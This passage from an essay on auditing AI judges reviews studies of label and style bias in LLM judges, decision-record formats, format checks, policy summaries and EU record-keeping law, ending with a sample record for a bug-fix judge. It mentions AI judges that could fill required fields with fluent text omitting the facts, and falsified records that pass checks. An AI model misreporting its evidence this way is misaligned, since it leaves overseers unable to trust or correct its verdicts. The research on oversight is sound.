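| Ties when the judge saw no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts that changed after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift toward the confident summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that matched the padding cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

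Fixing the evidence first made the verdicts far more stable. The rubric alone did not have this effect, and it made the judges more sensitive to style than they were without a rubric. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that when judges score qualities such as fluency, they can reward an assertive tone. Judges can also mistake padding for completeness. A rationale arranged under neat headings is not necessarily more reliable than a plain one, although the bug-fix requirements are less exposed to this problem because a test can settle them.

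The study is seriously limited because it does not establish that an evidence-first judge can still recognize a clearly better summary. Most of the evidence-first verdicts were ties, and a judge that always answered "tie" would have shown no influence from labels or style. The researchers report that judges almost unanimously preferred a language model's summaries to those of the older programs, but they don't say which protocol the judges used for that comparison.

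The results for swapped labels are also hard to interpret. Without labels, judges that gave a direct verdict chose the first summary in 46% to 55% of pairs. With the true labels, which marked that summary as a language model's work, they chose it in 75% to 100%. In the raw counts, they still chose it in 75% to 100% of pairs after the labels were swapped, although judges following the labels should have moved toward the second summary. A separate table does report a shift of 21 to 25 points toward the second summary, and the paper is inconsistent about which summary the swapped labels favored. These judges may have been responding to the order of the summaries or just to the presence of labels.

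Correcting the labels may also have raised the rate of changed verdicts by implying that the first answer was wrong. Under direct verdicts, Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were true or swapped. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the researchers corrected the labels partway through. A reviewer who questions a correct verdict could likewise cause the model to change it.

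The researchers ran each judge at temperature zero and reported no margins of error. They tested only summaries and did not measure the extra cost. The evidence-first protocol combines quotations, separate steps and a ban on new evidence, so we can't tell which of these helped.

Even so, the drop in changed verdicts is large enough to make the method worth trying. A company should test it on cases with a clear right answer before relying on it. The company should also remove irrelevant labels before the judge collects any evidence. In the study's prompts, the labels were visible while the judge wrote its notes, so they could have influenced which passages it quoted.

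In the bug-fix case, the software could save the test results and the relevant lines of code before the judge writes its findings, with a hash chain to expose later changes. The record would then show the gap under requirement three before the judge wrote anything persuasive about it.

### What else belongs in the record

Some causes of a bad verdict come from decisions that people made long before the judge saw the case. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, therefore want records of the whole process around an automated decision. They based this on English administrative law, which imposes no general duty to give reasons and usually asks whether officials followed a proper process. They divide the process into four stages:

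- **Commissioning:** why the organization wanted the system, what risks it considered and what it bought.
- **Model building:** how developers chose the data, and how they trained and tested the model.
- **Decision-making:** how people deployed and used the system, and what happened as a result.
- **Investigation:** who audited the system and what they disclosed.

For the bug-fix judge, commissioning records would show who wrote the five requirements and whether anyone considered other dangers. Test records would show whether anyone had ever tested the judge on a bug that destroys files. A reviewer can't learn any of this from the trace of one verdict, however complete.

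Cobbe and colleagues ask that records be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. They do not want organizations to record everything, because too much information can hide the important parts and expose private data. They also stress that records of each decision must show what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. In their framework, they argue for what to record but leave the choice of formats to later work.

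Brandes offers a format for a single decision. The record must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the material it cites must be able to do four things: explain the decision, see how far it applies, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses:

1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decider use?
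4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how did the decider apply it?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long is it valid?
7. What should nobody conclude from the result?
8. What must stay true for the result to remain valid?
9. Can someone else work out the decision again, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where?

Brandes justifies each of the ten questions by imagining a record that leaves it out and asking which use of the record would fail. Without question seven, for instance, people might read a pass for the bug fix as proof that the whole program is safe. The argument is sensible, but Brandes did not test whether readers find more errors when a record answers all ten questions.

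### What a format check can find

Software can check whether a record has the right form. To test how many defects such checks find, Brandes wrote three fictional records, one each about a label in a dataset, permission to publish an image, and a change to a clinical trial's registration. Brandes then made 164 altered copies, each with one defect.

| Defect | Copies | Caught by the basic format check |
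|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record conflict | 30 | 0 |

Three additional checks caught the other 113. This is weak evidence about real records, because Brandes designed both the defects and the checks. A more revealing result is that the basic check accepted a record even though all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty.

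All four checks accepted the false record mentioned earlier. In the true version, the people who labeled an item disagreed, and so did a model that had suggested a label. Brandes rewrote the disagreement as unanimous agreement and changed 15 values in all. The false record was clear, complete and consistent, so a reviewer could expose it only by comparing it with a log that the decider had not written.

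Another record passed every check even though the decision was wrong. It truthfully reported that a system had applied a rule to a change made before a trial began, but the rule was for changes made after that point. No general check could detect this error, but a reader could find it by comparing the dates. Because an honest record lets reviewers find mistakes, a company should not penalize an AI judge during training for recording evidence against its own verdict.

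The 25 platform statements described earlier, 23 of them from a single day, had other gaps. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. All 25 identified the decision-maker and the restriction, but none explained how to challenge the decision or whether it could be reproduced. The database has no field for either, although platforms must give the affected user information about appeals.

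Under a stricter reading of the grading rules, only one statement fully explained how the platform's rule applied. It concerned a browser extension that the platform removed for requesting two named permissions it did not use. A developer could check that at once. In another statement, the required field for the facts contained only the French word for "empty". An AI judge could fill the same field with fluent text without giving the facts, and that omission would be harder to spot.

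### Summaries of a judge's overall policy

Another approach is to describe how a judge decides in general. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, did this for two AI judges that detect harmful content. Their method works as follows:

1. For each decision, another language model suggests ideas that support it and ideas that count against it.
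2. LIME, the explanation software described earlier, picks out the words in the text that most affected the decision.
3. A model discards any idea that those words do not support. What remains becomes a short explanation. For example, a judge wrongly called a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful because of the distressing imagery, despite the cooking context.
4. Software groups similar ideas from many decisions and merges them into a set of general rules.

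Depending on the dataset, the rules agreed with one judge's decisions in 71% to 98% of cases and with the other's in 57% to 97%. Gajcin et al. then asked 18 colleagues to predict a judge's decisions on ten prompts. People who had these rules were right 60% of the time, and people who had rules from an older method were right 58% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. No group worked without rules, so we can't tell whether either set helped.

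The participants struggled to understand the rules, but the rules were also inaccurate. On the study's dataset, the rules matched one judge's decisions 74% of the time and the other's 60%, so even someone who applied them perfectly would often have predicted the wrong decision.

A policy summary is still useful for deciding what to investigate. If the rules for the bug-fix judge included "pass if a well-known engineer wrote the code", the company would know which cue to test. But the summary can't show whether a particular fix is safe, so it belongs with the records about the judge, not in the record of each verdict.

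### What European law requires

European law requires several kinds of record and explanation, with different dates and different readers.

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must support automatic logs throughout their lifetime | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | The same dates |
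| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems can get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting services that restrict content or accounts must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons | Already in force |

In July 2026, the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 12 and 14. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new 2027 date covers systems used on their own in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. An AI judge that screens job applicants could be covered, but one that checks bug fixes probably would not be.

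The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation. That right therefore took effect more than a year before the duty to keep logs that could help someone check an explanation. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain because the EU also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

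Article 17 of the Digital Services Act is the most specific about what a record must contain. A platform's statement of reasons for restricting content must give the facts, any use of automation, the rule applied, why the content broke that rule and how to appeal.

Article 12 of the AI Act does not specify which records would settle a claim or require a second log from an independent source. Zhao and colleagues note that the technical standards for logging were still unfinished in September 2026. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to recognize the risk of over-reliance, which is different from measuring how many errors they catch. An explanation under Article 86 could accurately list the main elements of a decision but omit an irrelevant cue that changed it. A company could comply with all of these duties and still not know whether its reviewers can recognize a wrong verdict.

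### A filled record for the bug fix

The following record combines the formats above for the bug-fix case. It assumes the same four successful tests and one missing test, but the software now withholds the overall verdict until every requirement has a test result. The last column shows whether experiments or only arguments support each field.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The fix, code version 7c41, meets all five requirements in version 3 of the rubric | Argument: a reviewer can't check a vague claim (Zhao and colleagues) |
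| Test results | Requirements 1, 2, 4 and 5: one run each, all successful, with commands and raw output attached. Requirement 3: no run | Experiment: results recorded at their source exposed falsified logs (Dai and colleagues) |
| Missing test | Stop the program after each step of saving, then check for a complete old or new file. Command attached | Argument: the reviewer can run it without trusting the judge |
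| Quoted evidence | Requirement 3: lines 210–214, which appear to keep the old file until the new one is complete | Experiment, on news articles: relevant passages let people check facts faster with about the same accuracy (Irons and colleagues) |
| Order of events | Evidence fixed at 10:06, findings written at 10:07 | Experiment, with the limits described above (Tapwal and colleagues) |
| Removed from the inputs | The author's name, the coding agent's own summary and earlier scores | Experiments for names and scores: labels and earlier scores shifted verdicts. Argument for the summary |
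| Findings | Requirements 1, 2, 4 and 5: met. Requirement 3: undecided. Overall verdict: none yet | Argument: missing evidence does not prove a fault (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Meaning of "data loss" | Damage to files already on the disk, but not loss of unsaved changes. The product manager decided this on November 3 | Argument: readers need to know the rule and who set it (Brandes) |
| Limits | No tests on network drives. The findings lapse if anyone changes the saving code | Argument: people may otherwise read too much into a pass (Brandes) |
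| Authors of the record | The judge wrote the findings, its software wrote the log, and another team's server recorded the tests | Experiment (Dai and colleagues) and a formal proof (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Challenges | Anyone who finds a damaged file can ask the storage team for a new test | Argument: a challenge needs somewhere to go (Brandes) |

The record leaves out any general argument for the fix. The judge's full reasoning can stay in the trace for anyone looking for contradictions, but reviewers should not read it first. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, a checklist linked to the full trace did not help people catch more errors, so the layout of this record might not help either. The record's main advantage is that the reviewer can run the missing test instead of deciding whether to believe an explanation.

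Nobody has tested this combination of fields. A company could test it by giving half of its reviewers this record and the other half an ordinary trace with a written rationale, then comparing their catch rates, false alarms and time per case on the same verdicts. Some verdicts should contain planted errors, including cases where every field is complete but a test is too weak to find the fault. Reviewers who approve those cases are probably checking that the fields are filled in, not whether the tests could have found the fault.
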